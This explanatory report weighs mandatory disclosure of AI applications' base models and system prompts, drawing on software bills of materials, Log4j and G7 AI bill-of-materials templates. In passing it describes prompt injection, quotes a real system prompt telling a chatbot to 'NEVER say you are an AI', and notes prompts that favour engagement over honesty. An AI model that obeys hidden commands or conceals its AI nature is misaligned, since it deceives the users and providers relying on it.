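# Should AI applications be required to disclose their underlying models and system prompts?

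## What an AI application is made of and what could be disclosed

An AI application is a product or service that uses one or more AI models to do a task for its users. Examples include a chatbot on an airline's website, a coding assistant, and a tool that summarises doctors' notes. Most companies that offer such products use a model trained by another company, which they rent or download. They write standing instructions for the model, connect it to their own documents and software, and put their own name on the result. Customers usually cannot see which model produced the answers or what instructions the company gave it.

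Some researchers and governments want companies to disclose the models and system prompts behind their AI applications. A few jurisdictions already require AI vendors to disclose system prompts, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026), a study of how users regard those prompts. Many proposals call for an "AI bill of materials", which lists models, datasets and other parts and is adapted from the component lists used in software security. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) considers those lists still valid for AI systems because AI systems are also software. Whether a disclosure requirement would do any good depends a great deal on which part of an application it covers, so this section first describes the parts.

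### Models and the companies behind them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, distinguishes models from systems (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A model is a program that processes inputs to make predictions, classify things or generate content. A system combines one or more models with other components, such as the content filters and user interface that turn a general-purpose model into a chatbot.

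An AI application runs on a trained model, called its base model. The organisation that trained the model is the developer, and the organisation that builds the application and offers it to users is the application provider. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, but the harder cases for disclosure involve two or more companies.

Training produces the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning means training the model on additional data, usually to suit it to a particular task. This changes the weights, so a fine-tuned model can behave differently from the original even if it keeps the same name.

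An application provider can use either a hosted or an open-weight base model. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. The provider sends it text over the internet and gets text back, but never holds the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can verify its copy by checking the file's hash, but a company that uses a hosted model cannot, because it has no file to check. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so two people who get the same hash can be confident they hold identical copies. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes for any model components they make available to others, so that the recipients can verify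 what they received.

### One message through a claims chatbot

Suppose a home insurer puts a chatbot on its website to help customers with claims. The insurer is the application provider, and it built the chatbot on a hosted model from a large AI company, the developer. A customer writes that a burst washing-machine hose has ruined the kitchen floor and asks whether the policy covers the damage.

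The message goes first to the insurer's server. Software there screens it for things like card numbers, which the insurer does not want to pass to another company. The software then searches the insurer's files and retrieves the water damage clause from this customer's policy and a page of internal guidance on what evidence to ask for when a floor is damaged. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets the answer draw on information that was never in the model's training data.

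Next the software assembles one long input. The input begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application provider places before the user's messages. Suppose the insurer's prompt runs to two pages. It gives the chatbot a name and a polite tone, restricts it to home claims, forbids it from estimating payouts, and instructs it to steer customers to the online form before offering a phone call. The retrieved passages, the earlier conversation and the customer's question follow the prompt.

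The insurer also attaches settings. One lists the tools, which are programs the model can call, such as one that looks up a claim's status. Another caps the length of the answer, and a sampling setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. The insurer may also set a routing rule that sends easy questions to a cheaper model and hard ones to a better model. Tools, retrieval, filters, sampling settings and routing together make up the configuration.

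All this goes to the developer's servers, where the developer may add its own instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says that OpenAI may insert messages into the input, and that the businesses using its service "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of them. The model then generates its reply piece by piece. If the reply depends on the status of a claim, the model generates a request to the lookup tool, the insurer's software runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues. Some models also generate intermediate reasoning before they reply, which OpenAI withholds from users and application providers, except perhaps in summary.

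The reply returns to the insurer, where a final filter checks it for promises of money. The customer reads that the policy covers sudden leaks from appliances and that the online form is the quickest way to claim.

The form may really be the quickest way, or the insurer may want fewer phone calls. The customer can't tell which, and may attribute the advice to the AI. Neumann and colleagues warn that users can mistake the effect of a system prompt for a trait of the model. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the prompts of 88 commercial products, points out that even a well-trained model can mislead people if its system prompt puts engagement ahead of honesty.

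Instructions from different sources can conflict, so developers train their models to rank them. In OpenAI's ranking, the company's fixed rules come first, then its other system-level instructions, then the application provider's, then the user's. The model should therefore follow the insurer's ban on payout estimates even if a customer asks for one, and OpenAI's fixed rules even if the insurer asks for something they prohibit. Text in a tool's output has no authority by default, so the model should ignore a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page. OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully follow the document that sets out this ranking. A system prompt is therefore better evidence of what the application provider asked for than of what the model did.

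For the claims chatbot, control and visibility divide roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Insurer | Insurer; it also passes through the developer's servers |
| Retrieved documents | Insurer | Insurer; the customer sees only what the answer repeats |
| Tools, sampling settings, routing | Insurer, within the developer's limits | Insurer, and the developer in part |
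| Instructions that the developer adds | Developer | Developer |
| Base model's weights | Developer | Developer |
| Filters | Insurer and developer, each for its own | Each sees its own |
| Question and answer | Customer writes the question; the model generates the answer | Customer and insurer; both texts also pass through the developer's servers |

No one sees the whole stack, not even the developer, which cannot see everything that happens on the insurer's side. The insurer could not comply with an order to disclose "everything", because it has never seen the weights or the instructions that the developer adds. If the insurer had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, it would have the weights, and no other company would be adding instructions.

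The model's name alone would not describe the chatbot either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that users of the company's products also deal with memory, custom instructions, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies.

Inconsistent terminology also makes a rule harder to draft. OpenAI calls the application provider "the developer" and reserves "system message" for text that OpenAI adds. ETSI uses "developer" for anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, so the insurer could be both a developer and what ETSI calls a "system operator". A law requiring "the developer" to publish "the system message" would apply to different companies depending on whose definitions it used.

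### Four choices inside one word

Neumann and colleagues describe the wider debate on AI transparency as one about what to reveal, to whom, and how. Anyone who writes a disclosure rule for AI applications has to answer all three questions, and it helps to split the "how" into when the provider must update the disclosure and how anyone checks it.

The insurer could name a family of models or an exact version. It could disclose the full text of its system prompt, a summary, or only the fact that a prompt exists. Even a generous disclosure can be partial. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes system prompts for its consumer chat apps. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, praised the company for posting past versions as well as current ones, but regretted that it leaves out two other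 products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search turned on use versions that are not published there, so someone who searches the web with Claude cannot look up the instructions that applied on that page.

Companies could disclose information to the public, business customers, independent auditors or regulators. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that companies that deploy AI disclose, among other things, what people use it for and which groups use it, but would let them share the demographic data only with auditors and agencies. Companies could also limit disclosure of prompts and configurations in this way.

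The timing of disclosure matters because a provider can change a system prompt in seconds. Neumann and colleagues traced the edits that xAI made to the prompt of its chatbot Grok over one week in July 2025. On 9 July the company deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. On 12 July it added a similar line. On 15 July it added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. A copy filed with a regulator at the start of that week would have been out of date before the week ended. A rule could require a filing only at launch, a new filing after each change, or a dated log that the provider keeps and produces on request. ETSI recommends such a log for changes to system prompts and other configuration, and lets developers share it with operators and users.

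Unless someone checks a disclosure, people have to take the provider's word that it is accurate. The insurer could deposit a hash of each new prompt with a regulator, which would stop it from quietly swapping in a different text later but would not prove that the chatbot ever ran on that prompt. An auditor could inspect the live system, or outsiders could question the chatbot and compare its behaviour with the published text.

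People who agree on disclosure can disagree on all four. Suppose a consumer advocate and an investigator at the insurance regulator both want disclosure about the claims chatbot. The advocate wants the current system prompt on a public web page, because customers deserve to know about the line on phone calls, and does not much care which version of the model the chatbot uses. A confidential file held by the regulator would not help the customer with the ruined floor. The investigator wants the exact model version, the full configuration and a dated history of every change, in order to reconstruct what the chatbot told one customer on one day last March. A public page showing only today's prompt would not help with that. The investigator would take all this in confidence, and might well oppose the advocate's web page if the prompt also lists the kinds of claim that the chatbot refers to the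 fraud team.

Actual supporters of disclosure are split in the same way. Willison favors publishing prompts. Lin and colleagues call the secrecy of system prompts a serious gap in trust and accountability, but would keep the prompts confidential for security reasons. They propose that companies submit prompts to independent auditors before launch, and that the public see only whether a product was certified.

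### Questions that sound similar

Telling users that they are talking to an AI is separate from disclosing the underlying model or system prompt. The claims chatbot could state in every reply that it is an AI while its provider kept the model and prompt secret, or the provider could publish both and still let customers believe that they were chatting with a person called Emma. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested whether current systems disclose that they are AI and found that they do so unreliably. The behaviour fails in common uses, is easily overridden by adversarial instructions, and varies between companies. The two kinds of disclosure overlap when a provider uses the system prompt to make a chatbot conceal that it is an AI. Lin and colleagues quote a real prompt containing the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Honesty about being an AI is only one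 of the eight dimensions on which they score a prompt.

The insurer could not publish the training data for a hosted model, because only the developer knows what the model was trained on. Training data records also serve a different purpose from prompt records. ETSI's standard has developers record where and when they got public training data, so that they can work out whether a reported attempt to plant malicious data reached their own datasets. A separate provision covers logging changes to prompts.

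### The claims for and against

Supporters of disclosure say it would help auditing, because an auditor who knows the model, prompt and configuration can test the application that customers actually use. They say it would also speed up incident response, because companies that depend on a model could quickly learn that a flaw in it affects them. Finally, they say it would help with misuse attribution, which means tracing a harmful output or service to the model, application provider and user behind it.

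Critics argue that a published prompt helps attackers, who can study the wording of a safeguard and look for a way around it. They also say application providers would lose trade secrets, since a competitor could copy a prompt that took months to refine. Some object on principle to compelled speech, in which a government forces a company to make statements against its will. Others point to the work of writing the disclosures, updating them after each change and answering questions about them.

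## What software bills of materials have achieved

The hope that disclosure would speed up incident response comes from software security. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. Since 2021, governments have promoted SBOMs and sometimes required them. There is less evidence that SBOMs work than one might expect after five years of policy, though people who want an equivalent for AI applications often assume that they do.

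### From a flaw to a patch

Programmers usually build on existing packages, many of them free, and those packages rely on other packages. A package that a program uses directly is a direct dependency, and one that comes in through another package is a transitive dependency. So a company can easily be running code that nobody on its staff chose or has heard of.

Log4j was code of that kind for many companies. It is a free Java library that programs use to log their activity, such as failed requests and user logins. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, traces the vulnerability to a feature that Log4j's volunteer maintainers accepted in 2013. The feature let the library look up outside data while writing a log entry. An attacker who got the right text into the log could make Log4j fetch code from another computer and run it.

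An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. It became public on social media on 9 December, and the maintainers released a fixed version, 2.15.0, the next day. The flaw received the catalogue number CVE-2021-44228 and the highest possible severity score. Within five days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it.

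Every organisation had to work out where it used Log4j. The maintainers had no list of users. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* reports that more than 35,000 Java packages were affected, over 8% of the largest public repository.

Suppose the home insurer with the claims chatbot also runs a payments program from an outside vendor. The program contains Log4j only because the vendor's programmers used a reporting package that depends on it. If the vendor supplies an SBOM, one of its several hundred entries reads "log4j-core, version 2.14.1", with a standard identifier and a note that the reporting package needs it. The security notice for CVE-2021-44228 lists the versions that have the flaw. The insurer's scanning software checks every SBOM on file for those versions and finds one in the payments program. Staff then limit the program's network access, press the vendor for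 an update and install it when it comes.

The search takes minutes and doesn't require a reply from the vendor. It is also useful when it finds nothing. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the current guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, says that recipients should be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the component isn't on the list. That only works if the list is complete. If the vendor's list had left out the reporting package's dependencies, the insurer would have wrongly concluded that it didn't need to patch.

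The list helps the insurer find the flawed software but does little to help fix it. The insurer still needs a new version from its vendor. In this case it would have needed several, because researchers kept finding flaws and the maintainers issued three more fixed versions before the end of December.

### Why a match may be a false alarm

A match shows that a component is present, not that an attacker can exploit it. Some engineers who could not upgrade Log4j in time deleted the one file inside it that contained the vulnerable lookup code. If the insurer's vendor had done that, the SBOM would still have listed log4j-core 2.14.1, and every scanner would still have flagged it. Other programs contain a vulnerable function but never call it, or call it only on text that no outsider can influence.

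The Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) is meant to deal with this. In a VEX statement, a software producer declares a product's status for a particular flaw as "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) reports that the usual advice is to keep these statements in a separate document linked to the SBOM. That makes sense because knowledge about a flaw can change overnight with no new release, while a component list changes when the software does.

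Few producers issue VEX statements, which declare whether a known vulnerability affects a product. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a one-day discussion in July 2025 among 12 participants from six US government agencies. Participants said that companies do not write VEX statements unless someone instructs them to, and that sharing information about vulnerabilities can expose a company to legal liability. They also traced the idea of VEX to a large supplier that wanted to spend less on customer support. A producer that declares its product "not affected" avoids having to write a patch, so customers have some reason to doubt the declaration.

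### Who must produce a list, and who may see it

Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, started the American push for SBOMs. It required officials to write guidance under which companies selling software to the federal government would give buyers an SBOM or publish one. That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, issued the first "minimum elements", the seven data fields that any SBOM should contain: the supplier, component name, version, other unique identifiers, dependency relationships, author of the SBOM and timestamp.

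Accounts differ on how binding the order was. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) describes it as a mandate for software sold to federal agencies. The agency staff who met in 2025 described its SBOM language as voluntary, and some vendors had treated it that way. When agencies asked for SBOMs in contract negotiations, vendors replied that they could not produce them, handed over partial ones, or admitted to using open-source software without saying which. One participant had got results by relying on the agency's size, which small agencies cannot do.

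In 2022, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-22-18, which required agencies to collect signed statements from software producers that they followed secure development practices. It let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM as well. The statements cover how a company works but don't disclose what went into the product. Participants in the 2025 discussion compared this to a clean kitchen that can still turn out dangerous food. A January 2025 executive order would have added machine-readable evidence to the statements, but a later order withdrew that part.

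The requirement for signed statements ended on 23 January 2026, when Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, rescinded M-22-18 and its companion memo, calling their requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) interprets the change as a move away from a single approach for every agency. Agencies can still contract for the right to a current SBOM on request, and Vought advises those buying cloud services to ask for one that covers the live system.

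By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires an SBOM for products with digital elements. The requirement applies from December 2027, according to *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026). But the SBOM only has to cover the product's top-level dependencies. The insurer's payments vendor could therefore comply by listing the reporting package, without listing Log4j.

Medical devices come under a separate American law, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. Manufacturers applying to sell a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM. The statute does not give hospitals a right to a copy.

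| Rule | Who must produce an SBOM | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal purchasing, since January 2026 | Suppliers whose contract with an agency calls for one | The agency, on request |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements sold in the EU | Market surveillance authorities on request; customers if the manufacturer agrees |
| US medical-device law | Makers of internet-capable devices that contain software | The FDA |

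None of these rules requires suppliers to publish SBOMs. Suppliers mostly share them with customers or regulators, which limits their value as a precedent when campaigners cite them in support of public disclosure of AI systems.

### What the July 2026 update changed

CISA issued its new minimum elements for software bills of materials on 29 July 2026, together with agencies from at least a dozen other countries. The document replaces the NTIA's version. It creates no legal duty, but in practice buyers can cite it as a baseline in contracts.

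Its most important change is that it calls for every component to be listed, including transitive dependencies at any depth. The 2021 version called only for top-level dependencies, because the tools of the time could not manage much more. A vendor following the new version would have had to list Log4j.

The number of data fields rises from seven to 17. Each component now needs a licence and a hash. Several other new fields describe the list itself, including the tool that generated it, the tool's version, and whether the tool examined the source code before the build or the finished program afterwards. A digital signature shows who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the list is accurate. CISA leaves checks on accuracy and completeness outside the document's scope. CISA also adds no fields specific to AI, and refers readers to separate guidance from the G7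 Cybersecurity Working Group.

A smaller change, which may matter more to anyone designing a disclosure rule, requires authors to say whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld. Under the old rules, a vendor could leave a field blank and the customer could not tell why. Customers may now treat a list as incomplete if the author withholds essential component data.

CISA also replaced a 2021 element, under which recipients were asked to tolerate mistakes, with one on updates and corrections. It said SBOM data has improved so much that recipients can expect it to be accurate, but tests of the tools that generate SBOMs do not support that claim.

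### How accurate the lists are

In the largest of the tests, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 popular projects from GitHub, a code-sharing site. Reliable tools should produce nearly the same list of packages for the same project, but average agreement between pairs of tools was about 8% for projects in C and C++, 13% for Java and 10% for Python. The researchers repeated the test a year later, in October 2025, with newer versions of all six tools, and agreement had not improved. The newer versions matched the earlier versions of the same tools on only about half of the packages.

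Those averages make things look somewhat worse than they are, because they include tools that barely worked. One of the six found no packages in a later test on Python. The best pair of tools agreed on 64% of packages in Java projects, which is still far too low to rule out a flaw because the affected component isn't listed.

Two tools can agree because they make the same mistake, so Wang and colleagues determined by hand which packages 100 Python projects really depended on, 660 in all. The best tool, made by GitHub, found 58.5% of the packages in the 36 projects for which it produced a usable list. The other tools that found any packages found between 12% and 43%.

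The projects are partly to blame. About three-quarters of those 660 packages came with no stated version, so tools had none to record. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically, explains that when a version is missing, a scanner must either flag flaws that may not apply or ignore the component. The insurer could not have determined from an entry reading "log4j-core, version unknown" whether its copy was vulnerable.

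Prado and colleagues studied why the tools disagree. They ran three of them on 2,050 projects written in JavaScript and 1,276 written in Rust, and compared the output with each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package an installation uses. For the JavaScript projects, cdxgen listed 99% of the packages in the lockfile, Syft 44% and Trivy 33%. For the Rust projects, Syft listed 100% and Trivy 84%.

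The JavaScript scores were low mainly because the tools' makers disagreed about what belongs on the list. Syft and Trivy tend to leave out packages that programmers use only to build or test the software. That is reasonable for someone concerned only with attacks on the running program, but it is a serious omission for anyone worried about attacks on the programmers' own tools. The SBOM standards do not settle whether to include these packages, so each tool's makers have decided for themselves, and Syft applies different rules to different types of JavaScript project.

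Other failures are harder to excuse. Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM for projects without a lockfile. None of the three tools filled in the supplier field, one of the seven fields the NTIA asked for in 2021. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of 186 open-source projects in which only 7% of the SBOMs contained every field on the NTIA's list.

These differences also affect the search for security flaws. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an experiment in which Imtiaz and colleagues ran nine scanning tools on one application. The number of vulnerable dependencies the tools reported ranged from 17 to 332. The choice of tool could have meant the difference between days and months of work for a security team.

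A vendor should be able to do better than most of these results because it has its own lockfiles and build records. The score for cdxgen shows how close to complete a good tool can get with that material. But a customer who receives a list has difficulty telling whether it was prepared carefully.

### Whether anyone uses them

Surveys of companies suggest that SBOMs have become popular. *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025) cites a 2022 Linux Foundation survey in which 76% of 412 organisations were working on SBOM adoption. Wang and colleagues cite another Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing SBOMs or planning to. But these figures could include organisations that had done little so far, and respondents to the 2022 survey were unsure what value an SBOM would have for their customers.

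Studies of what organisations do are less encouraging. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* cites research finding that only 46% of GitHub projects that use a tool for generating SBOMs publish them. For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) interviewed 61 practitioners at nine companies that had made a point of securing their supply chains. Even at these companies, the practices that guard against attacks through third-party components were at an early stage. The researchers chose the companies as leaders in the field, so ordinary companies are probably further behind.

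Much less is known about how recipients use SBOMs than about their supply. One participant in the 2025 government discussion had found the quality of the data and tools frustrating. Others said that an SBOM needs to be combined with other sources before anyone can act on it. One had even asked a vendor for the source code in order to generate a trustworthy list, though having the source code makes the vendor's own SBOM largely unnecessary.

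One participant praised SBOMs for removing the need for a full analysis of every new version of a product, because staff could pick out just the components that needed to change. This is one of the few first-hand reports of a real benefit, though the benefit is unrelated to emergencies.

### Whether they reduce harm

Log4j should have shown the value of SBOMs, but when the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used them, none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board wrote cautiously that SBOMs "theoretically should enable" such a search.

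This is weaker evidence against SBOMs than it might seem. The flaw came to light only five months after the NTIA published its minimum elements, and participants in the 2025 discussion recalled that there were no SBOM tools in 2021. Hardly any suppliers had written SBOMs by then, so SBOMs could not have helped many customers. Still, they played no known part in the example that supporters cite most often.

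The Board found that the organisations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j. This supports the general idea of keeping an inventory, and the Board recommended better SBOM tools for that reason. But the same organisations also had technical resources and mature processes for handling risk, so it's hard to say how much the inventory contributed. They also managed without SBOMs from their suppliers. Everyone else had to rely on substitutes, such as the public catalogue of vulnerable products that CISA compiled during the crisis with help from researchers and vendors.

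Later research shows that the method can work technically. Zhang and colleagues describe a study that ran 1,151 SBOMs through scanning tools and found many known flaws, more than 80% of them of medium or high severity. The study was about detection and does not show whether the scans led anyone to patch sooner or helped them avoid a break-in.

CISA says that SBOMs significantly improve response times, but it gives no figures. To test this fairly, researchers would have to wait for the next flaw on the scale of Log4j and record how long organisations took to find every affected product. They would need to compare organisations with similar security budgets, some with SBOMs from their suppliers and some without. Measuring harm would be harder. The Board could not find an authoritative record of who had been attacked through Log4j, because many organisations had never collected the information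 and reporting was largely voluntary.

### The objections

Defenders of SBOMs have a fairly good answer to the complaint about accuracy. Prado and colleagues found that most of the disagreement between tools is systematic, so clearer standards could remove much of it. They want each entry to record how the tool found the component and why it is listed, for example because the software needs it to run or only for testing. Customers could then filter a long list themselves instead of receiving a short one with no explanation. These are still proposals, however, and Wang and colleagues found no progress over the year they tracked.

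Another complaint is that SBOMs are paperwork. Hamer and colleagues note that companies at earlier meetings had described producing SBOMs as a box to tick, with suppliers doing the minimum. Supporters reply, correctly, that people were never supposed to read these files, since software can check thousands of them overnight. But somebody still has to install the software, keep the files up to date and respond to the alerts. One participant hoped that companies would update old components to avoid the embarrassment of listing them, which would require less work from customers but would happen only if companies expected someone to look.

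Both sides argue about cost with very little data. Vought calls the old federal requirements burdensome but does not estimate their cost. The Board, which was sympathetic to SBOMs, acknowledged expert warnings that cataloguing components in depth can take a prohibitive amount of labour. However, one federal department spent 33,000 hours responding to Log4j, roughly a year's work for sixteen people. Good SBOMs would have saved only the hours spent searching for it, and the Board does not say how many hours that was.

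Providing SBOMs is more burdensome for cloud services, which can change many times a day. CISA says that sending a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both sender and recipient. It suggests letting customers retrieve a snapshot automatically when they need one. AI applications that run on hosted models change in much the same way.

The last objection is that a component list helps attackers. Someone who knows that the insurer runs log4j-core 2.14.1 can go straight to an attack that works. This makes little difference to mass attacks. In the Log4j episode, attackers didn't need a list because they tried every system they could reach, hundreds of times a second. A patient attacker with one target would gain more, because probing takes time and may set off alarms.

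Suppliers usually share an SBOM only with the people who need it, and CISA's guidance allows them to control access. This confidentiality prevents independent researchers from checking the lists. If the payments vendor's SBOM leaves out Log4j, only the insurer is in a position to notice, and it is unlikely to, because it asked for the list to find out what was in the program.

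## What an AI bill of materials would list and where the analogy fails

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published an official template for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements*. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries issued it with the European Commission. The template followed a shorter statement of the idea, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The French agency, ANSSI, describes the template in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as guidance on what people can reasonably expect from such a list.

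The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that voluntary security guidance often ends up in contracts, insurance questionnaires and procurement rules.

### The G7's fifty fields

The template has 50 fields, which the G7 group calls elements, in seven clusters.

| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
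|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, when, and with which tool |
| System-level properties | 9 | The application's name, version, components and data flows |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, description, hash, licence, training methods |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Origin, content, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a list of hardware |
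| Security properties | 4 | Safeguards, certifications, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

These are in addition to the ordinary SBOM fields, so an application provider would still list its software packages. Lineage, the record of which earlier models a model came from, belongs in the model description with the model's capabilities and known limitations, rather than in a separate field.

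The template has no field for the system prompt. The nearest thing is "security controls", where the examples include defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in text the model will read. The home insurer could report that its claims chatbot has such a defence and leave out the chatbot's two pages of instructions. CISA's general SBOM guidance lets authors leave out files that aren't code, but also lets them include configuration files that matter for security. A system prompt is a plain text file, so the insurer could follow the guidance whether it listed the prompt or omitted it.

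The working group also considered a field for how much an AI system can decide or do by itself. It accepted that this would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could cause, but left the field out because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements.

### A list for the claims chatbot

Suppose the insurer calls its chatbot Claims Assistant and rents a model called Larkspur 2 from its developer. Both names are invented. A shortened AIBOM might look like this.

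| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System name and version | Claims Assistant 3.2 |
| System producer | The insurer |
| System components | Larkspur 2; database of policies and claims guidance; claim-status tool; card-number filter |
| Data flow | Customer to insurer's server to developer's server, and back |
| Intended application area | Home insurance claims |
| Model name | Larkspur 2 |
| Model producer | The developer |
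| Model version | Unknown (the developer supplies a name but no version number) |
| Model hash | Unknown (the insurer has no file to hash) |
| Model lineage | Unknown |
| Training datasets | Unknown |
| Security controls | Filters for card numbers and for promises of money |
| System prompt | No such field |

This list follows the template even though it has gaps. The G7 group tells authors to write "unknown" for the version if the model's producer doesn't provide one, and for the hash if they have no access to the file. The insurer can describe nearly everything it built itself, but for the model it can give little more than the name on the invoice. With an open-weight model, it could fill in the hash, usually the version, and perhaps the lineage, but it would often still have to write "unknown" for the training data.

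### The case for a shorter list

Some of the best-informed critics of the G7 template want AIBOMs to succeed. One is Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs, first at the NTIA and then at CISA. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that the template cannot serve as a baseline because the G7 group calls its minimum elements "not mandatory", and because fields such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties" are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

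The first objection seems weak, since CISA's SBOM elements create no legal duty either and people still treat them as a minimum. The objection about open-ended fields is stronger, because the chatbot's entry for "security controls" could be one line or forty pages, and software could not compare it with another company's entry.

Friedman and Leiserson also criticise how the G7 group produced the template. Software companies, open-source programmers and security researchers helped develop the original SBOM elements through an open process, but the G7 experts did not build on that kind of participation. They warn that if governments require AIBOMs before there is agreement on the contents, each customer will ask for something different and vendors will oppose AIBOMs altogether.

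Their own list has nine fields for each model: name, version, identifiers, a hash or equivalent, licence, supplier, original creator, lineage, and links to documentation. The fields for datasets are similar, plus one for the data's sensitivity. They count the documents an application retrieves as a dataset, so the insurer's claims guidance would need an entry. A full SBOM would accompany these entries. They consider other facts about datasets important but not ready to standardise, including the data's country of origin and how it was cleaned and filtered. They also leave safeguards and intended uses for later, because there is no agreed vocabulary for describing them.

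Their list has no field for the system prompt either.

The memo's model legislation would give an official and a working group from industry, universities and civil society 540 days to set the minimum elements. Government contracts would have to require AIBOMs within another 180 days. Because this would take about two years, Friedman and Leiserson also propose a rule that could start immediately. Producers would have to know what is in their products, be able to answer questions about the risks, and keep track of what they don't know, but they would not have to give anyone a list. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep this kind of inventory for software that handles card data.

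The US Commerce Department adopted a similar arrangement for internet-connected cars. According to Morgan Lewis, it first proposed that importers and manufacturers file an SBOM or a hardware list every year. After complaints that the information was sensitive, it instead required them to certify that they had checked their suppliers, keep supporting records, and produce those records on request.

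The interim rule is weak because outsiders must take the company's word, backed only by contract law and penalties for false claims. Friedman and Leiserson admit that it would not meet policymakers' long-term needs, because the aim is to give users the information. Still, it would do some good at little cost. A company that has bought a finished chatbot may not know whose model is inside, and the rule would require the vendor to find out.

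### Formats and generators

Automatic checks need lists in a common format. CISA names two in wide use, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP, a software security organisation. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies often choose SPDX to track licences and origins and CycloneDX to manage vulnerabilities. Both formats now have entries for models and datasets.

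Rajbahadur and colleagues helped write the AI additions to SPDX, which came out in April 2024. The drafting group considered 103 fields, adopted 36 and made 11 of them compulsory. The researchers also asked ten practitioners outside the group, who had not seen the draft, what they would want in such a list. SPDX could accommodate everything they asked for except configuration and deployment, which the group had left for a later version because the information is hard to capture. This is a large omission for an application like the claims chatbot, because configuration is much of what the insurer contributed.

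Filling in the fields is harder than defining them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It ran an OWASP generator on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The generator scores its own lists for completeness from 0 to 100. The average score was 54 and the highest was 68.7.

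Every list had a model name and version, and 73% had a licence. Only 39% named any dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had a safety assessment. Nearly all had the description field filled in, but only 211 had more than a placeholder there.

The documentation is probably a little better than the scores suggest, because the generator may have missed some of it. The generator recorded no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, and it is hard to believe that none of them documented one. The researchers acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

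Other tools may do better. *AIGen* (2026) describes one that takes structured data from a company's own development records and uses a language model to write the descriptive parts. In a trial on eight projects, it was accurate on the structured fields and weaker on the prose. But even a good generator needs source data. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that when a multinational software company tried to automate its lists for other companies' models, web scraping and outside databases could fill only 40% of the fields.

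### What has to be true for the list to work

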